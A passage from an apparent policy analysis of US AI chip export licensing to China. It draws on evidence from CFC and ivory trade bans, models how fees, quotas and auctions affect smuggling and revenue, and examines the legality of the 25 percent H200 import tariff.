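The same problem has returned with hydrofluorocarbons, a later generation of refrigerants. The Japan Times (2024) reported that American agencies were using AI tools to pick out suspicious shipments.

CFC buyers had fewer alternatives than chip buyers do. Boroshok reports that by the end of 1995, garages had converted only 5,000 of the roughly 90 million cars with air conditioning. The other owners needed CFC-12 or an expensive conversion, so they would pay a high price for a small quantity. Chinese AI companies can use domestic chips or rent computing power abroad, so they are probably more sensitive to price. The supply of contraband CFCs was also easier to expand, because factories in developing countries could still make them legally, while a handful of companies make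 all the most advanced chips. Both differences suggest that the same combination of tax and quota would lead to less smuggling of chips than of CFCs.

Stockpiling should carry over to chips more directly. Retailers' inventories of ozone-depleting chemicals grew by 35 percent in the year to January 1994, and companies had stored an estimated 90 to 150 million pounds of CFCs by the time of the ban. Chinese companies that expect licences to end have a similar reason to buy early, though chips lose value as newer ones appear, whereas stored CFCs became more valuable.

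### Whether legal ivory displaced poached ivory

Ivory provides a test of what happens when a government adds lawful supply to a banned market, which the refrigerant case can't show because its quota only shrank. CITES, the treaty organisation that regulates trade in endangered species, banned international trade in ivory in 1989. In July 2008 it approved a one-time sale, and four southern African countries sold 62 tonnes to China and 45 tonnes to Japan. Supporters expected the lawful ivory to lower prices and reduce poaching.

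Hsiang and Sekar (2016), in *Does Legalization Reduce Black Market Activity?*, concluded that the sale had the opposite effect. They used records of elephant carcasses from 77 sites in Africa and Asia, where field workers judge whether each animal died naturally or was killed by poachers. Using the share of carcasses that were killed illegally corrects for differences in elephant numbers and search effort.

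The average share of illegal kills was 34 percent before the sale and 50 percent afterwards. Allowing for gradual trends, Hsiang and Sekar estimated that the share jumped by 13 percentage points in 2008. At a typical site, that meant a 66 percent increase, from about 7 illegal kills a year to nearly 12. They also estimated from seizures that smuggling out of Africa rose by 71 percent.

Hsiang and Sekar offer two explanations. Legal ivory may have made poached ivory easier to hide, and it may have attracted new customers by making ivory respectable again. Some evidence supports the first. In China, every large legal carving came with a photo identity card, and dealers reportedly sold carvings without their cards so they could reuse the cards for carvings made from smuggled tusks.

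In *A Statement from the MIKE and ETIS Technical Advisory Group* (CITES, 2016), the treaty's technical advisers rejected the study, objecting that it gave a site with a handful of carcasses as much influence as one with hundreds. When they gave more weight to sites with more carcasses, the jump disappeared and poaching rose gradually from 2006 to 2011. They also noted that other events in 2008, such as the financial crisis, could have affected the ivory trade.

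Do, Levchenko and Ma, in *To trade or not to trade elephant ivory?*, found that the jump occurred only at the smaller sites. Seven large sites accounted for more than half of the illegal kills in the data. At a site with three carcasses, reclassifying one can double the measured rate of poaching. If field workers had wrongly classified just seven of about 500 deaths as illegal in 2008, the jump would no longer be statistically significant. A large grant to the monitoring programme around that time might have changed how they classified carcasses.

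In *Evidence Should Be Used in Global Management of Endangered Species*, a reply submitted to the treaty's 2016 conference, Hsiang and Sekar (2016) said they had tested the alternative explanations and found no support for them. Chinese sales of gold, diamonds and jewellery did not jump in 2008, and neither did the poaching of rhinos, tigers or leopards in the data they could obtain. Their answer to Do and colleagues, quoted in Development Impact's *Weekly links September 30*, was that correcting errors in the reanalysis restored the jump at large sites.

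In a later version of their original paper, Hsiang and Sekar also weight the sites by size and still find a jump of 13 points. The advisers weighted each site by the number of carcasses found there each year, while Hsiang and Sekar used each site's average over the whole period and left out years with extreme natural deaths. A drought in 2009 killed so many elephants at two Kenyan sites that the choice of weights noticeably changes the result.

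Hsiang and Sekar's estimate is somewhat fragile even in their own tests. Including data from 2002, which they consider unreliable, lowers the jump to 10 points and makes it only marginally significant. *State-space models reveal a continuing elephant poaching problem in most of Africa* dates the wave of poaching from around 2007, before the sale.

Prices are also evidence against a large effect. Do and colleagues found no marked change in raw ivory prices in either Africa or China in 2008. Hsiang and Sekar note that prices can stay the same if easier smuggling lowers them while new customers raise them. That could explain the Chinese prices but not the African ones, because both changes should have led smugglers to pay poachers more.

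So it remains doubtful that the sale caused a sudden rise in poaching. But neither side found a lasting fall, though the sale was meant to reduce poaching. The governments of China and Japan released their ivory gradually, so the sale may have displaced some poaching without visibly changing the total.

Lawful chips could also hide unlawful ones. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) notes that export controls provide no way to check who is using a chip after its sale. A company could reuse the paperwork for a licensed H200 to cover an unlicensed one, much as dealers reused the identity cards.

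The effect on demand is less likely to apply to chips. *Systematic review of the impact of restrictive wildlife trade measures* cites evidence that the 1989 ban and the campaigns around it attached a stigma to ivory in America, Europe and Japan, which a lawful sale might weaken. Chinese companies buy chips for their computing power, and there is little sign of a similar stigma. Some avoid smuggled chips for fear of American sanctions, but licensing one chip doesn't make it safer to own another that arrived illegally.

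### How far lawful supply can displace smuggling

Ivory also provides an estimate that can be used directly in the displacement ratio. Do, Levchenko and colleagues (2021), in *The price elasticity of African elephant poaching*, estimate that a 10 percent rise in the price of ivory increases the illegal supply by only about 4 percent. Scarce ivory can raise prices, and high prices can increase poaching, so they used the price of gold, which moves closely with that of ivory, to isolate the effect of price on poachers.

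Suppose smuggling rises by *s* percent, and purchases fall by *d* percent, for each 1 percent rise in price. Starting from a total ban, the displacement ratio for a small number of licensed units is

*s* ÷ (*s* + *d*)

If *s* is 0.4, the ivory figure, and *d* is 1, each lawful unit displaces about 0.29 of an unlawful one. This assumes that buyers treat the two as the same product and that lawful units do not make smuggled ones easier to hide.

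| Rise in smuggling for each 1% rise in price | Displacement ratio if *d* is 1 |
|---|---|
| 0.4% (ivory) | 0.29 |
| 1% | 0.50 |
| 2% | 0.67 |

The value of *s* is probably higher for chips. Poachers have to find and kill more elephants to increase supply, while chip smugglers can place larger orders with distributors in countries where sales are lawful. This would make licences better at displacing smuggled chips than lawful ivory was at displacing poached ivory. The advantage would shrink if manufacturers had no spare chips, or if enforcement in those countries made large orders hard to hide.

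## Choosing the fee and the licensed volume

Evidence from other goods gives only a rough idea of how chip smuggling would respond to a fee, so a government can't calculate the best fee for the real market. The small economic model introduced earlier can still show how the choice works and what a government gives up by pursuing each aim. In that model, a chip costs $20,000 on the world market, buyers in the restricted country want 1 million a year at that price, and the cheapest smuggling route adds $4,000 per chip.

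### Three real rates in an invented market

Cameron reported that rates of 50, 15 and 25 percent came up when Nvidia's chief executive bargained with President Trump over the H200. The table applies these rates to the model, assuming that there is no quota and that sellers pass on the whole fee. Because the model's market is invented, the results are not a forecast of what Washington could earn.

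The buyer pays the world price plus the fee. If the fee is a share *t* of that sale price, then in thousands of dollars it comes to

*f* = 20*t* ÷ (1 − *t*)

At 25 percent, the fee is $6,667 and a chip costs $26,667. Buyers want 833,000 chips at that price. Smugglers can deliver about 67,000 of them for less than $26,667 each, which leaves 767,000 for lawful sellers.

| Fee as a share of the sale price | Fee per chip | Licensed chips sold | Chips smuggled | Revenue |
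|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15% | $3,529 | 912,000 | 0 | $3.2 billion |
| 25% | $6,667 | 767,000 | 67,000 | $5.1 billion |
| 50% | $20,000 | 100,000 | 400,000 | $2.0 billion |

The 15 percent fee causes no smuggling because it is less than the $4,000 cost of the cheapest route. The 50 percent fee doubles the price of a chip. Smugglers then supply four-fifths of the market, and the government collects less than it would at 15 percent.

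These results depend on which price the percentage applies to. Covington's *U.S. Commerce Department Revises License Review Policy* (2026) describes the American charge on the H200 as a 25 percent ad valorem import duty, which is a percentage of the value of the goods. If that value is the price before the fee, the duty in the model is $5,000, smugglers bring in 25,000 chips and revenue is $4.25 billion. If it is the price including the fee, the duty is a third higher.

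The table also assumes no quota, but Beijing's case-by-case import approvals, which James reported, have much the same effect as one. A 25 percent fee might therefore cause no extra smuggling in practice.

### The revenue curve

Once the fee passes $4,000, each further $1,000 costs lawful sellers 50,000 sales. With the fee *f* in thousands of dollars, revenue in millions is

*f* × (1,100 − 50*f*)

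Revenue is highest at a fee of $11,000, about 35 percent of the sale price. At that fee, lawful sellers supply 550,000 chips and smugglers 175,000, and the government collects $6.05 billion. The gain from charging slightly more per chip would be offset by the loss from fewer lawful sales.

Without smuggling, the government would charge $20,000 per chip, license 500,000 chips and raise $10 billion. The possibility of smuggling costs it nearly $4 billion, even though smugglers supply less than a quarter of the market at the fee it actually chooses.

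As a rule of thumb, the revenue-maximising fee in the model is half the premium over the world price that a smuggled chip would fetch under a total ban. That premium is $22,000, so the fee is $11,000. The rule depends on straight-line relationships between price and quantity, so it is at best a starting point for a real market.

Economists call this relationship between tax rates and revenue a Laffer curve. *Fiscal Limits to Protectionism* (2026) notes that they have rarely applied it to trade policy, where the question is how far tariffs can rise before they reduce imports enough to lower revenue.

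Australia may have raised its tobacco excise past the point where revenue peaks. Marginal Revolution's *The smoking tax Laffer curve* (2025) quotes a news report that the excise on a cigarette tripled in a decade, to A$1.40, and now makes up 70 percent of the price of an average packet. Receipts rose to A$16.3 billion in 2019–20, but the government's March 2025 budget forecast only A$7.4 billion for 2024–25. Experts quoted in the report attribute the fall to a surge in black-market tobacco rather than a sudden drop in smoking.

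For years, higher rates had brought in more money, so the fall was hard to predict from past receipts. Smugglers need time to find suppliers and customers, so a fee that seems safe in its first year may be too high by its third. A government could watch for this by tracking declared sales and black-market prices after each increase.

### What each aim costs

A government that wants to eliminate smuggling can charge any fee up to $4,000, the evasion-proof fee when licences are unlimited. Fees at the upper end of that range make the most sense because they raise the most money and let in the fewest chips. A government that wants the restricted country to obtain as few chips as possible would ban sales.

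| Aim | Fee | Licensed | Smuggled | All chips arriving | Revenue |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Most revenue | $11,000 | 550,000 | 175,000 | 725,000 | $6.05 billion |
| No smuggling | $4,000 | 900,000 | 0 | 900,000 | $3.6 billion |
| Fewest chips | Sales banned | 0 | 450,000 | 450,000 | None |

Choosing the evasion-proof fee over the revenue-maximising one costs $2.45 billion in revenue. It stops 175,000 chips from being smuggled, but it also increases the total number of chips, lawful and smuggled, by 175,000, because cheaper lawful chips attract more buyers. The ban results in the lowest total, but it raises no revenue and leaves the whole market to smugglers.

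Near the peak of the revenue curve, a government can reduce smuggling without losing much revenue. Cutting the fee from $11,000 to $10,000 loses $50 million and prevents the smuggling of 25,000 chips, at a cost of $2,000 per chip. Cutting it from $5,000 to the evasion-proof fee of $4,000 prevents the same amount of smuggling but loses $650 million, or $26,000 per chip. So a government that cares even slightly about smuggling should charge less than the revenue-maximising fee, but it needs a much stronger reason to cut the fee to $4,000.

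A government more worried about the total number of chips entering the country should charge more than $11,000. Raising the fee to $12,000 also loses $50 million in revenue, but it keeps out 25,000 chips.

A total ban is much more expensive. The first licensed chip could carry a fee of almost $22,000, and it adds only half a chip to the country's total because it displaces half a smuggled one. The ban therefore makes sense only if keeping one chip out of the country is worth at least $44,000 to the government, more than twice the chip's world price.

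Adding a quota doesn't remove these conflicts, because a larger quota reduces smuggling but raises the total. To reduce both, a government has to make smuggling more expensive.

### Setting a fee that undercuts smugglers

Economists have studied the same problem in people smuggling. Auriol and Mesnard (2016), in *Sale of visas*, modelled a government that sells visas to migrants who would otherwise pay smugglers. They found that charging the smugglers' current price, or more, would not eliminate smuggling, because smugglers could cut their prices and still make a profit. A visa cheap enough to drive smugglers out of business would increase migration.

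Chips follow a similar pattern in the model. Under a ban, buyers pay smugglers $22,000 above the world price, but a $20,000 fee would not win over all of them, because smugglers could still profitably supply 400,000 chips. To do that, the fee has to undercut the cheapest smuggling route rather than the price smugglers charge under a ban.

The reasons for this differ somewhat. Auriol and Mesnard emphasise cartels, which can cut prices because they charge far more than their costs. In the chip model, smugglers compete with one another, but those using the cheapest routes still make a large profit when the price is high.

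Governments that legalise cannabis seem to have made this mistake. Auriol, Mesnard and Perrault (2023), in *Weeding out the Dealers?*, calculated "eviction prices", the legal prices that would put illegal dealers out of business. Actual legal prices are much higher in most of the American states that have legalised the drug, which leaves room for the black market.

The cost of the cheapest smuggling route is hard to observe, but a low black-market premium sets an upper limit on it, since smugglers don't carry chips at a loss for long. The 4 percent premium on B300 servers in late 2025 implies that the cheapest route added no more than 4 percent if smugglers paid about $550,000, close to the American list price, or about 14 percent if they paid $500,000. The 80 percent premium of April 2026 is less informative, because it may reflect the costs of the most expensive routes or a surge in demand.

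A government can also make lawful chips worth more to buyers. Auriol and colleagues recommend improving the quality of legal cannabis, and a chip seller could similarly offer licensed buyers repairs, software support and a warranty. If buyers would pay $2,000 for these services and smugglers couldn't supply them, the evasion-proof fee would rise by $2,000 minus the seller's cost of providing them.

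### How enforcement narrows the conflict

Auriol and Mesnard propose combining the sale of visas with enforcement. In a university press release about the research, *Selling visas could help eradicate 'booming' human smuggling trade* (2015), one of the researchers said that with stronger enforcement, visas would not have to be cheap to push smugglers out of the market.

The table shows the effect in the chip model if enforcement raises the cost of every smuggled chip, so that the cheapest costs $10,000 more than the world price instead of $4,000 more. Inspections and better records could help raise this cost. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) argues that smugglers could evade any one check, but that each check adds some cost, and the costs compound.

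| | Cheapest route adds $4,000 | Cheapest route adds $10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue-maximising fee | $11,000 | $12,500 |
| Revenue at that fee | $6.05 billion | $7.81 billion |
| Chips smuggled at that fee | 175,000 | 62,500 |
| Evasion-proof fee | $4,000 | $10,000 |
| Revenue at the evasion-proof fee | $3.6 billion | $7.5 billion |
| All chips arriving at the evasion-proof fee | 900,000 | 750,000 |
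| All chips arriving under a ban | 450,000 | 375,000 |

Eliminating smuggling now reduces revenue by $310 million, compared with $2.45 billion before. If the cheapest smuggling route added about $13,300, the fee that eliminates smuggling would also be the fee that raises the most revenue.

The conflict with the third aim remains, because even at the higher smuggling cost, the evasion-proof fee lets in twice as many chips as a ban.

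Some kinds of enforcement increase the revenue a government gives up by eliminating smuggling. Officers who investigate only large shipments make it harder for smugglers to expand but leave the first, small-scale routes as cheap as before. If this doubled the rate at which smuggling costs rise with volume, the evasion-proof fee would still be $4,000 and raise $3.6 billion. But the revenue-maximising fee would increase to $14,000 and raise $7.35 billion, so eliminating smuggling would mean giving up $3.75 billion. A government that wants to charge a substantial fee without causing smuggling has to raise the cost of smuggling small shipments as well as large ones.

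### Flat fees, percentages and computing power

A flat fee per chip is the simplest to calculate, since officials only have to count chips. However, buyers of weak chips would pay much more for the same computing power. A flat fee of $5,000 would add about $33,000 per H100-equivalent for an H20 buyer, compared with about $5,000 for an H200 buyer. This would give buyers a reason to choose fewer, more powerful chips.

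A fee per unit of computing power would remove that incentive and fit the aim of limiting the country's total computing power. At $5,000 per H100-equivalent, the fee on an H20 would be about $750. BIS could base the fee on total processing performance, the measure it already uses to decide which chips to control.

Any single measure leaves out something buyers value, such as the H20's memory bandwidth, so companies that bought H20s to run models would pay too little. Nvidia could also design chips with less of whatever the government charges for and more of everything else, as it designed the H20 around earlier limits. *Tariffs vs. Quotas with Endogenous Quality*, which models a foreign monopolist that can change its product, finds that the effects of trade restrictions depend on how much the least committed buyers value extra quality compared with the average buyer.

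Smuggling costs also limit this kind of fee. False papers and a detour cost much the same for a box of old chips as for a box of new ones, although losing the new ones to customs costs more. If smuggling adds $4,000 to the cost of any chip, a fee of $3,000 per H100-equivalent is cheaper than smuggling an H200. But a chip with twice the computing power would carry a fee of $6,000, so smuggling it would save $2,000. The incentive to smuggle would then be greatest for the chips that the government most wants to control.

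A percentage of the price is a compromise, because more powerful chips generally cost more. It also works better than a flat fee when a dominant seller marks up its chips. If Nvidia were the only lawful seller in the model and had unlimited licences, it would sell 425,000 chips under a flat fee of $5,000 per chip, raising $2.1 billion for the government. A fee of 20 percent would raise $2.8 billion from the same number of sales, because the government would get a share of Nvidia's markup.

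*The Comparison of ad Valorem and Specific Taxation under Uncertainty* (Kotsogiannis and Serfes, 2014) describes this as the conventional view of markets with few sellers, and examines whether it holds when sellers' costs are uncertain. In practice, though, a seller can reduce a percentage fee by declaring a low price for the chip and charging more for something else, such as installation.

Quotas raise the same question about units. If a quota counts chips, sellers will tend to fill it with the most powerful ones allowed. In August 2025, the House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party (2025) published a letter to the commerce secretary that proposed limiting China's aggregate computing power instead. It also proposed selling only chips marginally better than the best that China could make in commercially relevant numbers, a limit that would rise as Chinese chipmakers improved.

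### Auctioning the licences

When a quota makes chips scarce, a fixed percentage fee can leave much of the scarcity rent uncollected. With 200,000 chips licensed in the model, the rent is $18,000 per chip, or $3.6 billion in total. A fee of 25 percent of the $38,000 price collects $9,500 per chip, or $1.9 billion. Sellers and buyers share the other $1.7 billion.

The government could collect the rest by auctioning the licences. Competing bidders would offer up to $18,000 for each one, because a licence saves them that much compared with buying a smuggled chip. The government wouldn't need to know the cost of smuggling or the strength of demand, since bidders would take both into account.

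An auction also adjusts when the market changes. If every buyer's willingness to pay fell by $10,000, bids would fall to $13,000, the government would still sell all 200,000 licences, and smugglers would bring in 225,000 chips. With a fixed fee of $18,000, nobody would buy a lawful chip and smugglers would bring in 325,000.

This reasoning assumes the companies selling the chips compete, but Nvidia has few rivals. If Chinese buyers bid for licences, Nvidia could raise its price to $38,000, and the licences would be worth nothing. Krishna (1988), in *The Case of the Vanishing Revenues*, found that when a country auctions licences to import from only a few foreign suppliers, it raises no revenue unless the quota is quite restrictive. Krishna (1990), in *Making Altruism Pay in Auction Quotas*, proposed giving the producers part of the auction revenue, which reduces their incentive to raise prices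 and can restore the revenue.

Unlike those importing countries, Washington could sell Nvidia all 200,000 licences for a single payment, because the main sellers are American companies that need its permission. In the model, a lone seller facing a fee per chip would cut its sales once the fee passed $14,000, which limits revenue from the full quota to $2.8 billion. A single advance payment doesn't change the profit on each additional chip, so Nvidia would sell the whole quota and could pay up to $3.6 billion for it. To get that much, the government would have to estimate Nvidia's profit or persuade AMD to bid against it.

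Companies would pay much less if they thought either government might block the chips. A non-refundable fee would have raised money from the H200 approvals long before sellers shipped any chips, but sellers that foresaw the delay would have offered little. A refundable fee would attract higher bids because the government would bear the risk.

Auctions can also put licences in the wrong hands, because the highest bidder might be a front for a well-funded military buyer rather than a company with valuable commercial uses for the chips. The government would have to vet bidders before the auction and stop winners from reselling their licences.

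### Fixing the fee or fixing the volume

If the government knew everything about the market, it could fix either the fee or the volume and get the same result. In the model, a fee of $11,000 leads to 550,000 lawful sales, and an auction of 550,000 licences leads to bids of $11,000. The two policies give different results when the government is wrong about demand.

| Buyers' willingness to pay | Policy | Licensed | Smuggled | All chips arriving | Revenue |
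|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $10,000 lower than expected | Fixed fee | 300,000 | 175,000 | 475,000 | $3.3 billion |
| $10,000 lower than expected | Auctioned quota | 550,000 | 50,000 | 600,000 | $3.3 billion |
| As expected | Either | 550,000 | 175,000 | 725,000 | $6.05 billion |
| $10,000 higher than expected | Fixed fee | 800,000 | 175,000 | 975,000 | $8.8 billion |
| $10,000 higher than expected | Auctioned quota | 550,000 | 300,000 | 850,000 | $8.8 billion |

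The fixed fee keeps the price of a lawful chip constant. Smugglers have to match that price, so smuggling also stays constant, and only lawful sales change with demand. Under the quota, the total number of lawful and smuggled chips varies half as much as under the fee, but smuggling varies sixfold. Revenue is the same under both policies because the government started at the revenue-maximising point.

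If the government is instead wrong about the cost of smuggling, the fee stabilises the total better than the quota does. When that cost is $4,000 higher or lower than expected, the total stays at 725,000 chips under the fixed fee but varies from 675,000 to 775,000 under the quota. Smuggling varies less under the quota, from 125,000 to 225,000 chips, than under the fee, where it ranges from 75,000 to 275,000.

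Which kind of error matters more depends on the harm that chips do. Weitzman, in *Prices vs. Quantities* (1974), gave the standard analysis, using a regulator that must set either a price or a quantity before it knows the costs of compliance. To a close approximation, the advantage of setting a price is

σ² × (*C* − *B*) ÷ 2*C*²

where σ² measures the uncertainty about the cost of one more unit, *C* is how steeply that cost rises with quantity, and *B* is how steeply the benefit of one more unit falls. Setting a quantity is better when *B* is greater than *C*, because missing the right quantity is then expensive.

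For export controls, the quantity is the number of chips kept out of the restricted country. The benefit of keeping out one more is the harm avoided, and the cost is the lost value to buyers, sellers and the treasury. If each chip does about the same harm, *B* is close to zero and a fee equal to that harm works well. But suppose a military project becomes possible only once the country obtains 900,000 chips a year. Unlike the fixed fee, the quota in the table keeps the total below that threshold even when demand is high.

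Weitzman found that a quantity limit has another advantage when the costs and benefits of regulation rise together. This could easily happen with chips. A breakthrough that made AI more useful to the military would increase both what buyers would pay and the harm from each chip. Under a fixed fee, sales would then grow just when the government most wanted to restrict them.

His analysis assumes that companies obey the limit, but in the model smugglers replace half of any lawful supply that a quota withholds. His analysis also matters less if officials can revise the fee quickly, which they would need to do when black-market premiums move as fast as the B300's did.

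Kaplow and Shavell objected, in *On the Superiority of Corrective Taxes to Quantity Regulation* (2002), that Weitzman's case for quantities holds only if every unit must be taxed at the same rate. A government could charge more per chip as the total grew, which would discourage sales near a dangerous threshold without a rigid limit. For example, it could auction 550,000 licences and sell unlimited extra ones at $13,000 each. If demand were higher than expected, lawful sales would reach 700,000 and smuggling 225,000, and both figures would fall between those for the fixed fee and the quota.

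A newer argument for quantity limits applies even when the regulator can use any schedule of charges. Kang (2026), in *Prices vs. Quantities*, considers a regulator that knows the demand for a product and the average harm per unit, but not which buyers do the most harm. The regulator chooses the policy whose worst-case outcome is best. For a harmful product, that policy is a ceiling on how much each buyer can have, with no charge below it.

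For example, one company might want 100,000 chips and another 20,000. If each chip causes $5,000 of harm at either company, the total harm is $600 million. If the larger company's chips cause $10,000 of harm each and the smaller company's cause none, the average across the two companies is still $5,000, but the total rises to $1 billion, the worst case for that average. A ceiling of 40,000 chips per company reduces the worst case to $400 million. A moderate fee gives less protection, because the larger company may simply pay it.

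Kang finds that a uniform tax equal to the average harm is the best policy if the regulator has reason to believe that the keenest buyers do less harm than others. If keener buyers do more harm, the ceiling remains best.

It is hard to know which case applies to chips. The keenest Chinese buyers might be internet companies running shopping and video services, or developers training leading models that the military could use. This uncertainty is a reason to set a ceiling, such as the 75,000-chip limit that BIS seems to have applied.

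Kang's theory does not model smuggling or resale between buyers, which are important in the chip market. A company that reached its ceiling could buy from one that hadn't, or from a smuggler. The theory also counts buyers' gains as a benefit, which a government restricting a rival might not. In a version of the model for products with beneficial side effects, Kang finds that concern for revenue changes how strict the best policy is but not its form, which suggests that revenue does not strengthen the case for choosing a fee.

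Planning for the worst case doesn't always favour quantity rules. *Robust Procurement* (2025) studies a regulator that is uncertain about demand and finds that price and quantity rules can guarantee the same welfare in the worst case. Kang's preference for ceilings comes from uncertainty about which buyers are harmful, so a government that could vet buyers well would have less need for a ceiling and more reason to charge a fee.

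### When the regulator depends on the fees

All these comparisons assume that officials pursue the aim they were given, but revenue can change what they want. When Nvidia and AMD agreed in 2025 to give the US government 15 percent of their China revenue, Representative John Moolenaar warned against a precedent that "incentivizes the government to grant licenses", according to Export Compliance Daily's *US Cut of Chip Export Revenue to China Raises Legal Questions* (2025).

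The model gives some support to the concern that revenue would tempt a government to license more chips. Raising the number of licences auctioned from 200,000 to 250,000 would increase revenue from $3.6 billion to $4.25 billion. Auction revenue peaks at 550,000 licences, because beyond that point the fall in price outweighs the extra sales. With a fixed fee of $5,000 per chip, a government seeking revenue would have reason to keep approving chips up to 850,000.

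A binding quota makes it easier for officials to refuse a suspicious applicant, because other companies are eager to take the licence and the government loses almost no revenue. Without a quota, refusing a company that wants 10,000 chips could cost the government $50 million at a fee of $5,000 per chip.

Dependence on fees can also give a government a reason to enforce the rules, because buyers who turn to smugglers pay it nothing. How strong that reason is depends on the design of the fee. Enforcement that added $1,000 to the cost of each smuggled chip would have these effects in the model:

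| Design | Extra revenue from enforcement |
|---|---|
| $11,000 fee, no quota | $275 million |
| 200,000 licences, auctioned | $100 million |
| 200,000 licences, fixed fee of $5,000 | None |

In the first design, 25,000 buyers switch from smuggled to lawful chips and pay the fee. In the auction, smuggled chips become more expensive, so bidders offer $500 more for each licence. With a low fixed fee and a tight quota, enforcement costs money but raises no revenue.

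So the design that most rewards enforcement also makes it most costly to refuse a risky buyer, and nobody has tested which effect would be stronger for chips. Revenue gives officials a reason to stop smuggling only when it competes with licensed sales. They would gain little revenue by pursuing smugglers of Blackwell chips, which are more powerful than the H200, if the smugglers' customers had no interest in buying an H200.

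Who sets the fee also matters. Weitzman noted that if an executive agency sets prices while the legislature sets quantities, prices will be more flexible but may carry "more danger of caving in to special interest groups". A chip company has much to gain from persuading a few officials to lower its fee. An auction leaves less to negotiate because the bids determine the price, but companies can still lobby over the number of licences and who may bid.

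## Charging the fee: law, collection and objections

President Trump chose the fee rates for chip licences after talking to the head of the company that would pay them, and officials then had to find a lawful way to collect the money. The United States did not auction the licences or base the fee on a study of smugglers' costs.

### From 15 percent to 25 percent

The 15 percent arrangement of August 2025 covered Nvidia's H20 and AMD's MI308, and news reports said both companies had agreed to it. But Nvidia's general counsel, Tim Teter, told House investigators under oath on 2 December 2026 that the administration had "expressed an intent or expectation" that Nvidia would pay, and that he had refused because no statute or regulation provided for it. Nvidia paid nothing on the few H20s it shipped, according to Gooding's *Trump Named 8 Times in Nvidia Testimony*.

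Nvidia's statements at the time support this account. Export Compliance Daily (2025) reported that Colette Kress, the finance chief, had told investors that the government hadn't yet published a regulation on how to pay the 15 percent. The H20 licences brought in only about $60 million, so the government's share would have been $9 million. Teter's testimony doesn't settle whether AMD paid.

The 25 percent rate came in December 2025 with the decision to allow H200 sales. In a sworn interview a year later, which Cameron reported, Huang said that Trump first proposed 50 percent and that he himself offered 15 before they reached 25. The House Foreign Affairs Committee released the transcript with *Chairmen Mast and Moolenaar Release Complete Transcript of Jensen Huang Transcribed Interview* (2026).

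Teter, interviewed the next day, rejected the word "negotiated", according to Sharpe Research's *Nvidia's top lawyer* (2026). He said that the president was "casting around", asking what a fee of 5, 10, 15 or 25 percent would do to Nvidia's business, and that Huang explained the commercial consequences. The two accounts are compatible if Huang suggested 15 percent while explaining these consequences. In both, the president heard about the effect on Nvidia before choosing the rate.

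Huang also told the committees that Nvidia would have found it very difficult to make a profit at 50 percent, according to BigGo Finance's *Nvidia Discloses That Revenue-Sharing Demand for China Chips Once Reached 50%* (2026). He had an obvious interest in saying so, but the government has its own reason to avoid that rate. In the chip model, with a 50 percent fee and no quota, smugglers would supply four-fifths of the market.

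### Why the government can't simply charge for a licence

Two laws are obstacles to charging the fee. Article I of the Constitution provides that "No Tax or Duty shall be laid on Articles exported from any State." The Export Control Reform Act of 2018, under which BIS issues licences, also bars the government from charging a fee for submitting, processing or considering an application (50 U.S.C. § 4815). Teter cited both laws in explaining why Nvidia would not pay the 15 percent.

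The constitutional ban allows charges that pay for a service, but only within narrow limits. In *United States v. United States Shoe Corp.* (1998), the Supreme Court held that the government could not make exporters pay a harbour charge of 0.125 percent of their cargo's value, because value is a poor measure of how much an exporter uses a port. A 25 percent charge on chips would have the same problem if the government called it payment for testing. A laboratory does the same work on a $30,000 chip as on a $40,000 one, yet the charge on the second would be $2,500 higher.

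BigGo Finance reports that Huang called the 25 percent a licensing fee for inspecting the technology. A licensing fee would conflict with the 2018 Act, and the charge would be hard to justify by the cost of inspection. Elsewhere in the interview, according to *Trump got up to $1 billion from his Nvidia deal* (Taylor, 2026), he said it was neither a revenue share nor an agreement, and described it as a regulation. That description is closer to the legal form the administration chose.

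A company could also offer the money voluntarily. But a court might well treat the payment as a charge if the government would refuse the licence without it.

### How the import tariff collects the money

The Constitution lets the federal government tax imports, so the administration arranged for the chips to enter the United States as imports before going to China. BIS requires H200s to undergo a US laboratory test first, and White & Case's *President Trump orders narrowly targeted 25% Section 232 tariff* explains that importing the chips for this test triggers the tariff.

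The legal instrument is Proclamation 11002, published in the Federal Register as *Adjusting Imports of Semiconductors, Semiconductor Manufacturing Equipment, and Their Derivative Products*. Trump signed it on 14 January 2026 under Section 232 of the Trade Expansion Act of 1962. That section allows a president to restrict imports that the Commerce Department finds to be a threat to national security.

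The tariff identifies chips by performance rather than by name. U.S. Customs and Border Protection's *GUIDANCE* sets out two narrow performance ranges, which White & Case links to the H200 and the MI325X.

| Total processing performance | Memory bandwidth, in gigabytes a second | Chip that fits |
|---|---|---|
| 14,000 to 17,500 | 4,500 to 5,000 | Nvidia H200 |
| 20,800 to 21,100 | 5,800 to 6,200 | AMD MI325X |

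The H20 is much too slow to fall within either range, so this tariff would collect nothing on the chip for which the administration first wanted a share. It also would not apply to Nvidia's more powerful Blackwell chips. Huang told the committees that Nvidia would "of course comply" if the government asked for 25 percent on those too, but officials would have to add another range to cover them.

The proclamation rules out drawback, the refund of up to 99 percent of the duty that Customs normally pays when a company exports imported goods again. Drawback would have defeated the purpose of the tariff, because an exporter could have reclaimed up to $7,425 of the $7,500 duty on a $30,000 H200.

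Exporters may be able to avoid the duty by using foreign trade zones. These are sites in the United States where companies can store and process imported goods without paying duty until the goods enter American commerce. Customs fixes the tariff treatment of a covered chip when it arrives in a zone, but the duty falls due only on "entry for consumption", so an exporter might owe nothing on chips that a laboratory tests inside a zone before they are shipped directly abroad. BIS could prevent this by requiring proof of payment before each export.

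The tariff exempts chips for seven kinds of use in the United States:

- data centres that need more than 100 megawatts of new power for AI
- repairs and replacements
- research and development
- startups
- consumer electronics outside data centres, including gaming and cars
- civil industry outside data centres, such as factory robotics
- the public sector

These exemptions cover so many American buyers that White & Case expects the tariff to fall only on chips bound for re-export. However, an established company that wants H200s for a 50-megawatt data centre has no obvious exemption unless it uses them for research.

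The tariff also does not apply to most chips sold to third countries. An H200 shipped directly from Taiwan to Malaysia never enters the United States, so nobody pays the 25 percent. In the chip model, buyers have a reason to order through the untaxed country once the tax difference between destinations exceeds the cost of smuggling.

### Whether the tariff is lawful

*Nvidia's Top Lawyer Reveals Trump Negotiated Payment for China Chip Sales* (The Intellectualist, 2026) reports a claim by Representative Gregory Meeks, the senior Democrat on the House Foreign Affairs Committee, that the administration devised the tariff to get around Teter's warning that direct payments lacked a legal basis. The dates are consistent with this, but Meeks is a political opponent, and the order of events doesn't prove the motive.

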